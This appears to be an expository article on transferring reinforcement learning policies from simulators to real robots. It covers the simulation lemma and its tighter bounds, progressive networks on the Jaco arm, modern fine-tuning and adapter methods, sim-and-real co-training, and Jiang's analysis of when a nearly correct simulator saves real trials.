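# Transferring what is learned in a training environment to a test environment that differs from it

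## Training and test environments as two decision processes

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. It often learns in a different environment from the one where it will work. For example, a robot arm learns to grasp in a physics simulator, and then an engineer loads the result onto a real arm, where the friction, motors and camera images are all a little different. Roboticists call this step sim-to-real transfer, and they call the difference between the two environments the reality gap. They accept the gap because one computer can simulate thousands of robots at once without any risk of breaking a real one.

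How well transfer works depends on the task. Robots that learned to walk entirely in simulation now routinely walk on real ground with no further training, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Robots that handle objects typically still need some real data, because contact, deformation and vision all differ in simulation. To say more exactly when transfer succeeds, we need to describe both environments in the same terms, usually as Markov decision processes.

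A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for every state s and action a, a probability distribution P(s, a) over the next state and a reward r(s, a). The next state depends only on the current state and action. An episode lasts H steps, where H is called the horizon. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state; the rule may also depend on how many steps remain. The value of a policy is its expected total reward over one episode.

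For example, suppose a delivery robot drives on a narrow raised track. It has two states, on the track and off it, and two actions, slow and fast. On the track, a slow step earns a reward of 0.99 and a fast step earns 1. Once off the track, the robot earns nothing for the rest of the episode. In the simulator, it never falls off at either speed, but on the real track each fast step throws it off with probability 0.001.

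Let the horizon be 100. The best policy in the simulator drives fast throughout and has a value of 100 there, but 95.2 on the real track. The best policy for the real track drives slowly for 89 steps and fast for the last 11, when little future reward is at risk, and its value is 99.1. Training in the simulator's MDP instead of the real track's therefore lowers the robot's value on the real track by 3.8.

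### Where the two processes can differ

The delivery robot's two environments differ in one transition probability. Other parts of the MDP can differ as well.

| Part | Training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions | Fast driving never throws the robot off | Fast driving throws it off once in 1,000 steps |
| Rewards | Any parcel that reaches the door counts | A crushed parcel does not count |
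| Observations | The robot receives its exact position | The robot receives a blurred camera image |
| Set of states | The track is always dry | The track is sometimes wet |

Transitions get the most attention, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists dozens of ways to get them wrong. Simulators usually treat a robot's links as perfectly rigid, while real ones bend and vibrate under load. They rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops when the robot accelerates hard, reducing motor torque. They simplify contact, so a grasp that holds in simulation may slip on the real robot. Real motors also add lag and dead zones. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts such distorted actions in a separate category, though a command that the motor carries out late or weakly can also be treated as a change in the transitions.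 For dexterous grasping, *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) names noisy perception, actuator behaviour and contact physics among the main mismatches.

A reward mismatch is easier to overlook. In an example from *Physical AI*, a simulated assembly task rewards the policy when a part reaches the right depth, although the part would not hold in a real fixture. The policy then succeeds in simulation without doing the intended task.

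In a plain MDP, the agent sees the state itself. A robot with a camera sees only evidence about the state, so the model needs another distribution that links states to observations, which makes it a partially observable MDP. Observations can also differ between training and test outside robotics. Liu and colleagues apply the same scheme to language models that call software tools, and report figures from a study in which the users' language changed while the tools still expected English values. The error rate of GPT-5, a model from 2025, rose from 13.5% with English requests to 28.5% with Chinese ones, and that of Qwen3-Next-80B rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often chose the right tool but filled in its parameters in Chinese.

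The simulator and reality can each have states that the other lacks. Reality contains objects and layouts that are missing from the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a simulator's resets can place an object at an exact position with a preset velocity, which creates states that never occur in reality.

Most of the theory ignores nearly all of these differences. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (Jiang, 2018) and *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) assume that the two MDPs share their states, actions and rewards and differ only in their transitions. Theorems based on this assumption don't cover differences in observations, such as those caused by a robot's camera being out of focus.

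Not every mismatch matters. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) describe a room with a television showing static. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the room badly but still gives every policy its correct value. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is a difference between environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference between one policy's values in the two. A policy with a small performance gap can still be a bad one, since a robot that never moves may score equally badly in both environments. The loss from transfer is the value of the best policy for the real environment minus the real value of the policy learned in the simulator.

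### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, a classical result, bounds that loss using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities two distributions give each outcome. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. For a fast step of the delivery robot, the probabilities of being on and off the track are 1 and 0 in the simulator and 0.999 and 0.001 in reality, so the distance is half of 0.001 + 0.001, or 0.001.

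Suppose that the distance between P_sim(s, a) and P_real(s, a) is at most ε for every state and action, and that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. Write π_sim for the best policy in the simulator and π_real for the best policy in reality. In the finite-horizon form that Wagenmaker and colleagues give, the lemma is

V_real(π_sim) ≥ V_real(π_real) − 2H²ε.

With ε = 0.001 and a horizon of 10, the loss is at most 0.2 out of a possible reward of 10, or 2%. With the same simulator accuracy and a horizon of 100, it is at most 20 out of 100, or 20%.

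Running one policy in both environments side by side shows why. At each step, the two runs can be made to agree on the next state except with probability ε. Once they disagree, they may never return to the same state, and the policy can lose all the remaining reward, which is at most H. Each step therefore contributes at most εH to the difference in value, and all H steps together contribute at most H²ε.

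This covers one policy in two environments, whereas the loss from transfer compares two policies in one environment. To get from one to the other, split the loss into three differences:

- V_real(π_real) − V_sim(π_real), which is at most H²ε;
- V_sim(π_real) − V_sim(π_sim), which is never positive, because π_sim is the best policy in the simulator;
- V_sim(π_sim) − V_real(π_sim), which is again at most H²ε.

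They add up to the loss, hence the factor of 2.

The bound is loose for long episodes. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, observe that the usual proof adds another ε of misplaced probability at every step, even after the total exceeds 1. They instead track how much the two state distributions overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε)^t, which approaches zero but never becomes negative. For one policy in two environments with the same rewards, the difference in value is then at most H − (1 − (1 − ε)^H)/ε. No smaller general bound is possible, because some pairs of two-state MDPs attain this one, such as the delivery robot example at full speed. As before, the loss from transfer is at most twice this bound.

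| Horizon | Highest possible value | 2H²ε | Twice Lobel and Parr's bound | Delivery robot's actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 9.6 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 735 | 358 |

At a horizon of 1,000, the standard bound is twice the total reward available, so only the tighter bound is informative. At a horizon of 10, the robot loses no reward, because driving fast is also the right choice on the real track in such a short episode.

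The factor of the horizon squared also depends on the pessimistic assumption that mistakes are permanent. If someone puts the robot back on the track within five steps, the loss from each slip is at most about 5, and the expected loss over 100 fast steps is around 0.5. *Physical AI* describes the same contrast in imitation learning, where a policy copies an expert. The policy's shortfall relative to the expert can grow with the square of the episode's length. With suitable training, it grows only linearly if the expert could recover from any single deviation with little loss. Whether a long task is safe to transfer therefore depends a good deal on whether its errors can be undone.

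### Why training finds the errors

The lemma treats errors that raise a policy's simulated value the same as errors that lower it, but training favours policies whose errors raise it. Training ranks policies by simulated value, which is real value plus some error. A policy can rank first because it is good or because its error is large and positive, and the more policies training compares, the more likely it is to find one with a large positive error. Errors that lower simulated value make a decent policy look poor, so it is never used outside the simulator.

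The delivery robot is a small example of this. Its simulator is wrong about only one action in one state, but the policy that performs best in the simulator takes that action at every step. Comparing the simulator with records of cautious driving would have revealed no error.

Dann and colleagues criticise the usual way of building simulators from data, which is to minimise the average error of one-step predictions. A model can be right 99% of the time and wrong about one crucial transition, which a policy can then learn to visit repeatedly. The error is also averaged over data that a different policy collected. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the simulation lemma with a separate term for the divergence between the policy under evaluation and the policy that collected the data. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement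 Learning* (2024) argues that the role of error accumulation over the episode is overstated, and that the more likely problem is the one-step error itself, which is not small in the sense that the theory requires.

The problem has come back with learned world models, neural networks that predict what a robot's camera will show after each action. Many of them learn from human demonstrations, which contain few failures, so, as *Physical AI* notes, they tend to predict that actions succeed. A reward-seeking policy can exploit this error especially easily. *WoVR* (2026) describes prediction errors that build up over an imagined episode until the policy can exploit them. *HaWMPO* (2026) addresses the same difficulty by giving less weight in training to the stretches of imagined video that look most hallucinated.

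### Four levels of access to the test environment

Correcting an error requires evidence of it from the test environment. Each of the following cases depends on one of four levels of access to that environment.

Sometimes the designer has no access to the test environment. *Policy Learning for Robust Markov Decision Process with a Mismatched Generative Model* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2022) is motivated by medical treatment and self-driving cars, where experimenting with a half-trained policy may be too dangerous. The designer then has to assume how far reality may differ from the simulator, for instance by specifying a perturbation set, the set of changes that a policy must withstand.

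With recorded data, the next step up, the learner has logs of real runs but can't choose what they contain. The logs can support corrections only to the parts of the simulator that the recorded behaviour tested. For example, *Physical AI* warns that slow movements in free space reveal little about how fast a motor can respond. Some runs also have to be kept out of the fitting, because the runs used to fit the simulator can't show that the fit is accurate.

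In a trial, the learner chooses a policy, runs it for a whole episode in the test environment and observes what happens. The sample complexity is the number of trials needed to find a near-optimal policy with high probability. Jiang has the learner repeatedly compute a policy in the simulator, run it in reality and revise the simulator, and asks whether the sample complexity can depend on how many state-action pairs the simulator gets wrong rather than on the size of the whole environment. A trial shows what happens where the policy goes, so a slow delivery robot would never discover that at full speed it would leave the track in roughly one 100-step episode out of ten.

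The most permissive level of access is free sampling, which theorists call a generative model. The learner chooses any state and action and receives a next state drawn from the true distribution, so it can examine hard-to-reach states as easily as any others. Physical environments rarely allow this, because someone would first have to put the environment into the chosen state. Simulators often do, and Li and colleagues assume this kind of access to the training environment but none to the test environment.

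## Feature transfer from a simulated arm to a real one: progressive networks

If engineers can run trials in the test environment, a robot can start from what it learned in simulation and keep learning in reality, so the simulator doesn't have to be perfect. In *Sim-to-Real Robot Learning from Pixels with Progressive Nets*, Rusu, Večerík and colleagues (2016) tried this with a Jaco, a research arm with six joints and three fingers. The arm had to reach for a target using only camera images.

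The researchers transferred a neural network's features. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. In a network that controls an arm from images, early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour. Later layers respond to things that matter for the task, such as where the hand is relative to the target. These learned responses are the features, and learning them from scratch takes a great many images.

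The usual way to reuse a trained network is to fine-tune it, or continue training it on new data. But fine-tuning overwrites the old weights, so misleading early experience on the robot can destroy features that would have been useful later. Earlier that year, *Progressive Neural Networks* (Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2016) had instead proposed leaving the trained network unchanged and training a new one beside it, with access to the old network's activations.

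### How the columns connect

In a progressive network, each of these side-by-side networks is a column. Rusu and colleagues built theirs in three steps:

1. They trained a column in the simulator until its score stopped improving, then froze it, so that its weights could no longer change.
2. They created a smaller column for the robot and connected each layer above its first to the layer below in both columns.
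3. They trained the small column and its connections on the real arm. The frozen column also processed every camera image, but only to supply activations.

The activations of layer i in column k are

h_i^(k) = f( W_i^(k) h_{i−1}^(k) + Σ_{j<k} U_i^(k:j) h_{i−1}^(j) ).

The matrix W_i^(k) holds the weights within column k, and U_i^(k:j) holds the lateral weights from an older column j into column k. The function f replaces negative numbers with zero. The robot's column is column 2, so its sum has a single term, the contribution from the simulation column.

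Training can shrink the lateral weights at some layer towards zero, so that the old features there have almost no effect on the robot's column, or it can make the column depend on them heavily. Nothing passes from the robot's column back to the simulator's, so the policy learned in simulation stays intact. In practice, most lateral connections pass through an adapter, a small network that rescales and compresses the old activations.

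The two columns differ a lot in size. These are the figures for the version with memory:

| Layer | Simulation column | Robot column |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer (filters) | 16 | 8 |
| Second convolutional layer (filters) | 32 | 8 |
| Fully connected layer (units) | 128 | 16 |
| Memory layer, an LSTM (units) | 128 | 16 |
| Outputs | 28 | 28 |
| Total weights, with lateral connections | 299,000 | 37,000 |

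The simulation column has to learn the task from scratch, and a narrow network learned more slowly and ended with a lower score. On the robot, extra capacity didn't speed up learning, presumably because the new column could reuse so much from the simulation column. Of the 28 outputs, 27 control the arm's movement, three for each of its nine joints, which can turn either way at a fixed speed or stay still. The last output estimates the policy's value.

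### Starting from the old policy

If all the new weights were random, the real arm would begin by moving at random. Rusu and colleagues avoided this by treating the output layer differently. Its outputs depend on the last hidden layers of both columns:

output = U h^(1) + W h^(2).

They set U to a copy of the simulation column's output weights and W to zero. At the start, the combined network gives the same outputs as the simulation column for any image, so the arm follows the old policy. The robot column's hidden layers are random, but they do not yet affect the outputs.

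The network can still learn when W starts at zero, because the gradient for W is proportional to the activations h^(2), which aren't zero. The first informative update therefore gives W some non-zero entries, and from then on gradients also reach the layers below.

The copied policy matters because the reward was sparse. The arm received no reward unless its hand was close to the target. Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward than expected. If every episode ends with zero reward, no action becomes more likely and the policy doesn't improve.

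The training time on the real arm allowed about 1,200 full-length episodes. If the initial policy earns some reward in one episode out of ten, about 120 of those episodes will be rewarded. If it earns reward only once in 10,000 episodes, there is an 89% chance that none of the 1,200 will be. Rusu and colleagues call this the greatest risk of their approach.

### Reaching for a target

Each episode began with the arm in a random position and the target somewhere in an area of 40 by 30 centimetres. The network received a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. An episode lasted at most 50 steps, and the arm earned 1 point for every step on which its palm was within 10 centimetres of the target. Touching the table, hitting itself or exceeding a joint limit ended the episode. A good policy averages more than 30 points but less than 50, because the arm needs some steps to reach the target.

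Training in simulation took about 50 million steps, or more than a million episodes. A cluster of computers finished this in 24 hours. Rusu and colleagues estimated that the same training on the real arm would take 53 days without a break. At the arm's actual speed in later training, about 15,000 steps an hour, it would take closer to 140 days.

On the real arm, a person moved the target every third episode, while software tracked its colour and awarded points. Each method trained for about 60,000 steps, or four hours, roughly one eight-hundredth of the simulated experience. The progressive network scored 34 points, and fine-tuning the simulation column scored lower. Networks trained from scratch, whether wide or narrow, scored no points.

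The zero shows how much the simulated experience helped, but any method that started from the simulator's policy would have had that advantage. Only the comparison with fine-tuning tests the benefit of the frozen column, and a learning curve from one robot can depend heavily on luck or a well-chosen learning rate. Rusu and colleagues therefore repeated this comparison in simulation. They made a small or large change to either the colours or the camera's viewpoint, and trained 300 networks for each of the four changes, varying the random seed and the training settings. The progressive networks reached higher final scores and depended less on the settings. The second advantage is more useful on a real robot, where it is impractical to try 30 configurations and keep the best, as the team did in simulation.

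In a further experiment, a motorised pulley slid the target across the table and reversed direction at random. A second column trained directly on this task needed about 50,000 steps on the real arm, again around four hours. The team then trained the second column on the stationary target instead, this time with the joints' angles and speeds as additional input, and added a third column for the moving target. The third column received only the joint measurements and got all its visual information from the first two columns. It reached full performance almost immediately.

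The third column's head start came largely from the second column, which had already learned a task on the real arm with the real camera, so this saves less real-world training than it seems to. It does show that a robot can reuse features from one task to learn another.

### Frozen features compared with fine-tuning

*Progressive Neural Networks* reports a broader comparison on video games. The score is the area under the learning curve, as a percentage of the area for a network trained only on the new game. A score above 100 means that training on the old game helped, and one below 100 means that it hurt. Each cell gives the mean, then the median.

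| Method | Variants of Pong | Other Atari games | 3D mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze all but the output layer | 35 / 7 | 41 / 21 | 88 / 85 |
| Fine-tune the whole network | 181 / 160 | 133 / 110 | 235 / 112 |
| New column beside a frozen random column | 134 / 131 | 96 / 95 | 185 / 108 |
| New column beside a frozen trained column | 209 / 169 | 132 / 112 | 491 / 115 |

Frozen features are a poor basis for a new task if only the output layer can adapt. *PTRL* (2025) describes the same problem in walking robots. A policy transferred from one humanoid to another with two layers frozen earned less reward than a policy trained from scratch.

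Frozen features with a new column beside them do about as well as fine-tuning or somewhat better. The medians differ by only 9, 2 and 3 points, and the large difference in the maze means comes from a few mazes with enormous gains. Some of the benefit has nothing to do with transfer, since an untrained, frozen random column still raised the mean to 134 on Pong and 185 in the mazes.

The same experiments show which layers the network reused. When the new game was Pong flipped left to right, the network kept its old visual layers and relearned the layer that relates the ball to the paddle. When the new game had noisy images, it also had to relearn some of its early visual features. Transfer was worst in networks that relied entirely on the old visual layers, possibly because the old features quickly led to a mediocre policy that training then failed to improve.

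### Does the method assume nothing?

Rusu and colleagues write that they make "no assumptions about the relationship between tasks", which might even be adversarial. This is right in the sense that the equation lets the new column ignore the old one entirely. But a column that does so is learning from scratch, and learning from scratch on the Jaco scored zero points.

Their changes for the robot also depend on the tasks being alike. Copying the output weights makes sense only if the same joint commands are useful in both environments. They also left out the adapters at the output layer because the tasks complement each other. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022), a later paper on transfer between game variants, sorts transfer methods by their assumptions and more fairly places progressive networks under "suspected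 but unqualified overlaps between tasks".

Progressive networks are also less reliable at ignoring old features than the equation suggests. In *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts*, Kushawaha, Swikir and Abu-Dakka (2026) trained networks on twelve simulated manipulation tasks in sequence. A plain progressive network succeeded in 77.4% of attempts on average, compared with 90.3% for separate networks that shared nothing. The whole gap comes from two tasks, assembling parts and placing an object on a shelf. The progressive network never succeeded at either, while the separate networks succeeded in 86% and 90.5% of attempts respectively. They attribute this to the lateral connections always being active, so that a new column also has to take in features from unrelated tasks, which act as noise.

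For a sparse-reward task like the Jaco's, the copied policy must already earn some reward on the real robot. This requirement is looser when rewards are denser. Rewards for walking usually depend on speed and posture at every step, so even a stumbling robot produces a useful signal. *Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning* (2026) describes a humanoid whose simulation-trained policy failed at first on the real robot. After 80 to 590 seconds of real data, the robot stood more upright and walked more steadily.

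The method also needs hours of trials and a way to score them automatically. The coloured target made the Jaco's trials easy to score. Writing software that recognises success would be much harder for a task like folding laundry.

The simulated and real arms differed mainly in their observations. Rusu and colleagues describe the simulated arm's dynamics as "quite accurate", so the two MDPs had nearly the same transitions, but the blocky simulated images looked plainly different from the camera's. The 300-run test also changed only the observations, through different colours and viewpoints. These experiments are therefore good evidence that features can survive a change in appearance, but little evidence about transfer from a simulator that gets friction or contact wrong. An engineer can instead correct errors of that kind in the simulator's dynamics by using recordings of the real robot.

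### Fine-tuning becomes more reliable

Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues (2018), in *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics*, presented the Jaco result as a reason to use progressive networks for sim-to-real transfer. A few groups adopted them, and *A Continual Learning Framework for Adaptive Control of Modular Soft Robots* (2026) lists uses in sim-to-real control, in modelling an industrial robot and in handling objects within a robot's hand. But most recent work on adapting policies to real hardware uses simpler methods, and fine-tuning has regained much of its reputation.

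*What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) examines why fine-tuning so often ruins a policy that began well. Many reinforcement learning methods train two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. A critic trained in simulation overestimates the reward from some actions on the real robot. The actor shifts towards those actions, the robot enters states that were rare or absent in the critic's training, and the critic's estimates get worse.

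The main remedy is to reduce the critic's error before the actor changes much. As and colleagues update the critic 20 times for every actor update and also lower the actor's learning rate. In their analysis, M critic updates multiply the critic's error by at most q^M, where q is below 1 and depends on the problem. If q were 0.9, 20 updates would leave at most about 12% of the error. Keeping earlier data in the training mix also helps, as does collecting some real data with the old policy before changing anything.

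They tested these choices in more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a small race car. When the actor changed as often as the critic, fine-tuning did not improve the policy on any of the three. With the slower actor, the arm learned in about ten minutes to grasp a cube almost perfectly from camera images, although a person still had to reset the robot between episodes. The Jaco experiments used a different learning algorithm, which discards old experience, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, fine-tuning may have done poorly in 2016 as much because of how people fine-tuned as because it overwrote the old weights.

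### Small additions to a frozen policy

The idea of freezing the old network and training something new beside it has survived, but the new part is now often much smaller than a column. Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, add a low-rank adapter to each layer of a walking policy. If a layer multiplies its input x by the frozen weights W₀, the adapted layer computes

h = W₀x + BAx,

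where B is a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one. At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs gets 512 new weights beside its 65,536 frozen ones. Training starts with B at zero. As on the Jaco, the robot therefore begins with exactly the policy from the simulator.

On a real four-legged robot learning to jump, 60 minutes of training raised the average reward from −19 to −7, while full fine-tuning levelled off near −15. In tests of policy transfer between simulators, rank 1 also did better than ranks 2, 4 and 8. Daneshmand and colleagues conclude that the motor skills learned in simulation were largely right and needed only slight realignment. That is plausible for jumping and trotting on flat ground, but they expect stairs and rubble to need a higher rank.

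Adapting the actor while leaving the critic frozen never produced a good gait. The critic's estimates depend on what happens after each action, so a change in the dynamics can invalidate them even when the features are still useful.

A residual policy leaves the old policy unchanged and adds a correction to each of its actions. *HiL-ResRL* (2026) describes this as a mainstream way to refine pretrained robot policies. In *SPARR* (Guo, Akinola and colleagues, 2026), an arm learns in simulation to insert one part into another, using coordinates rather than images. On the real arm, a second policy uses images from two cameras to correct the first policy's movements. This avoids the Jaco's visual mismatch because all the images used in training are real.

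After half an hour of training on the robot, the combined policy succeeded in 95% to 100% of attempts on ten assembly tasks. Its success rate was 38.4% higher, in relative terms, than that of the simulation policy alone. Guo and colleagues also tested a standard learning method that had the same half hour of training and 20 successful runs of the simulation policy, but not the policy itself, and it performed poorly.

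They state two limits that also apply to the Jaco. The correction can't fix a simulation policy that almost never succeeds on the real robot, and the robot needs an automatic way to detect success. Ten years of better algorithms have cut training time from hours to minutes, but both limits remain. One way around the first is to transfer a policy for exploring from the simulator instead of a policy for the task.

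### Training on both kinds of data at once

Demonstrations can replace the automatic reward. A person steers the robot through the task a few dozen times, and the network learns to imitate the recorded actions. Simulated demonstrations are much cheaper, so Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, train one network on both kinds together. They minimise

L = α L_sim + (1 − α) L_real,

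where L_sim and L_real measure how badly the network predicts the demonstrated actions in each set, and α sets the weight of the simulated data. At α = 0.9, for instance, nine out of ten training examples come from the simulator, however few real ones there are. On a robot arm and a humanoid, adding simulated data improved real-world performance by 38% on average over real data alone. The simulated scenes didn't need to match the real ones closely.

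This method trains the network on simulated and real images together, so there is no later stage in which it could forget what it learned from the simulator. The features also have to work for both kinds of image from the start.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, begin with the same mixture, then let the network improve by trial and error in the simulator. During this second stage the network continues to imitate the real demonstrations, which keeps its behaviour usable on the real robot. They applied this to two vision-language-action models, large networks that turn images and a written instruction into robot actions. The table gives average success rates on four real tasks, with 20 to 50 real demonstrations each.

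| Training | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 9.1% | 26.7% |
| Real and simulated demonstrations | 40.0% | 45.9% |
| The same, then trial and error in simulation | 64.0% | 66.1% |

The figures come from one trained model per task, so small differences between them would mean little, but the differences here are large. All the reinforcement learning took place in simulation, and the real robot needed no automatic reward.

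Training first in simulation and then on real data still works well for such models. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) describes an arm that moves a chess king. With 128 real demonstrations, a model that had first trained in simulation succeeded in 18 of 25 trials, and one without that earlier training succeeded in 2. With 32 demonstrations, the first model succeeded in 7 trials and the second never gripped the king.

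### Where separate columns are still in use

Separate frozen columns are still attractive when a robot has to learn many skills in sequence without losing any. They also have two drawbacks that the Jaco experiments were too small to reveal. In the original design, the number of weights grows with the square of the number of columns, and someone has to specify which column to use for each task.

Kushawaha and colleagues address both problems. They replace each full lateral connection with a low-rank one and multiply its output by a learned number between 0 and 1, called a gate. Between layers of 400 units, a full connection has 160,000 weights, while one of rank 8 would have 6,400. Training can shut out an unhelpful column by lowering the gates on its connections. With these changes, average success on the twelve simulated tasks rose from 77.4% to 97.8%, compared with 90.3% for separate networks.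 A language model reads the instruction and picks the column for each step.

They then used the method on a real arm, with 30 demonstrations for each skill. The arm had to empty a glass, hang up another, open a box, put a bowl and a cup inside, and close the box again. It completed the whole sequence in four of five trials. In the column for closing the box, 27% of the signal came from columns trained in simulation, 53% from skills the arm had learned in reality, and 20% from the column itself.

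These shares measure the strength of each contribution but not how much it helped, and Kushawaha and colleagues didn't train the real arm without the simulated columns for comparison. In their simulated tests of transfer between different arms, the share from the oldest simulated tasks shrank as demonstrations accumulated. For one task it fell from 42% with 10 demonstrations to 25% with 50, and for most others it fell to 3% or less. The real arm also located objects by printed tags rather than by their appearance, so the experiment didn't test transfer between simulated and real images, which was Rusu and colleagues' purpose in using the columns.

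## When a nearly correct simulator saves no real data

The Jaco arm needed only four hours on the real robot because it started from features and a policy that came from a simulator. But Jiang proved that a more accurate simulator does not always reduce the number of real trials a learner needs. A simulator can be wrong about only one action in one state, and the learner may still need nearly as many real trials as it would without a simulator.

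Jiang measures a simulator's accuracy by counting its mistakes. A state-action pair is incorrect if the total variation distance between its simulated and real next-state distributions exceeds a tolerance ξ:

TV(P_sim(s, a), P_real(s, a)) > ξ.

The number of incorrect pairs is highest at ξ = 0, where any error makes a pair incorrect. For any tolerance below 0.001, the delivery robot's simulator has only one incorrect pair, driving fast on the track.

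Jiang wants the number of real trials to depend on this count, the horizon and the desired accuracy, but not on the number of states or actions.

### A wall with one gate

Jiang uses a grid example to show why this aim cannot be achieved without further assumptions. An agent starts in a room and moves one cell at a time. A wall of N segments separates the agent from a reward of 1, and one of the segments is a gate. The episode ends when the agent reaches the reward or runs into a solid segment, so each episode tests one segment.

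The simulator copies the room exactly, except that its wall has no gate. It is therefore wrong about only one state-action pair, stepping forward from the cell in front of the real gate. But the simulator would be the same wherever the gate was, so N different real environments each differ from it in one pair, and the agent can learn which of them it is in only through real trials.

Suppose the gate is equally likely to be in any of the N segments, and the learner tests k different segments. It finds the gate with probability k/N. If it fails, it can guess one of the untested segments, which adds 1/N, so it ends up with the right policy with probability (k + 1)/N.

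For a wall of 300 segments, the learner needs 199 trials to reach a probability of 2/3 and 299 to be certain. For 3,000 segments, it needs 1,999 and 2,999. If the room keeps the same depth, the number of states and the number of trials both grow in proportion to N, while the number of incorrect pairs stays at one.

The simulator's error at the gate is as large as possible, since the simulated and real outcomes have nothing in common. When rewards are noisy, a small error can be just as harmful. Jiang's formal proof uses a multi-armed bandit, a problem with a single choice among actions whose average rewards the learner doesn't know. One action earns a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + ε, and every other action earns it with probability 1/2. The simulator uses 1/2 for all of them, so its only error is a difference of ε for one action.

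Telling a probability of 0.6 from one of 0.5 takes on the order of 1/0.1² = 100 attempts, and the learner may have to do this for every action. With 1,000 actions, that is on the order of 100,000 attempts. If the learner makes a series of choices instead of one, the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially with the number of choices. Two actions at each of 20 steps lead to more than a million end states, any of which could be the special one.

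### Why a high simulated value isn't enough

No policy earns any reward in the simulator with the solid wall, so its best achievable value is 0, while the best in reality is 1. An obvious way to rule it out is to accept only optimistic simulators, meaning those whose best achievable value is at least as high as in reality.

But suppose the simulator has a gate in the wrong segment. Its best value is now 1, so it passes the test. It has two incorrect pairs, one at the false gate and one at the real gate, which it still shows as solid wall. The learner heads for the false gate, runs into the wall and corrects that error. The simulator then has a solid wall again, and the learner still has N − 1 segments to choose from.

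Jiang points out that the learner could have made this simulator without help, by taking the solid wall and drawing a gate in a random place. Nothing a learner can invent for itself can reduce the number of trials it needs.

### Staying optimistic after every correction

The misplaced gate makes the simulator optimistic at first, but the optimism disappears with the first correction. Jiang therefore requires it to survive. Take any subset X of the incorrect pairs and replace the simulator's transitions with the real ones on X only. The result is a partly repaired model, M_X. The condition is that

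V*(M_X) ≥ V*(M_real) for every subset X of the incorrect pairs,

where V* is the best achievable value in a model. The empty subset counts too, so the original simulator must also be optimistic.

Two errors give four partly repaired models. For the misplaced gate, the best value is 1 if the learner corrects neither error, both errors, or only the missing gate. If it corrects only the false gate, the best value is 0, and the condition fails.

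Now suppose the simulator shows the real gate and five false ones. The real gate is open in all 32 partly repaired models, so the best value is always 1. The learner tries the six gates and identifies the real one after at most five failures, whether the wall has 300 segments or 3,000.

The same reasoning works beyond the grid. At every stage, the learner computes the best policy in its current model and runs it in reality. If the policy earns about as much as the model predicted, it is nearly optimal, because the prediction was at least as high as the best value achievable in reality. If it earns clearly less, it must be visiting a pair that the model gets wrong, and enough trials will reveal which one. Each shortfall therefore leads towards a correction, and the number of possible corrections is limited. This argument bounds the number of trials needed by Jiang's algorithm for repairing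 the simulator.

| Simulator of the wall | Incorrect pairs | Lowest best value after any corrections | Most trials needed to locate the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 1 | 0 | N − 1 |
| One gate, in the wrong place | 2 | 0 | N − 1 |
| Real gate and five false ones | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Every segment open | N − 1 | 1 | N − 1 |

The last row shows that optimism alone does not save trials either. A designer can always satisfy the optimism condition by opening every segment, but each segment opened wrongly adds an incorrect pair. The simulator saves trials only if it is optimistic and has few errors.

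Read as strictly as it is written, the condition fails even if one partly repaired model falls just short of the best real value. Jiang therefore also gives a weaker guarantee that needs no optimism. The learner's policy should come within ε of

min over X of V*(M_X),

the lowest best value among all the partly repaired models. If the condition holds, this benchmark is at least the best real value, and nothing changes. Otherwise the guarantee drops to the benchmark.

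For example, suppose the real room also has a second opening that leads to a smaller reward, say 0.4, and the simulator shows that opening correctly but blocks the main gate. The simulator's best value and the benchmark are both 0.4, although correcting the simulator's one error would raise its best value to 1. The learner will therefore get the smaller reward but may never discover the larger one. Without the second opening, the simulator shows a solid wall and the benchmark is 0, so the guarantee holds even if the learner gets no reward.

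The drop can also be tiny. A pessimistic simulator of the delivery robot might show every fast step throwing the robot off the track. The simulator's best policy drives slowly for 99 steps and fast for the last one, and earns 99.01. The best policy for the real track earns 99.06. The benchmark is therefore only 0.05 below the best real value, even though the simulator is almost completely wrong about fast driving.

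### Can anyone tell whether the condition holds?

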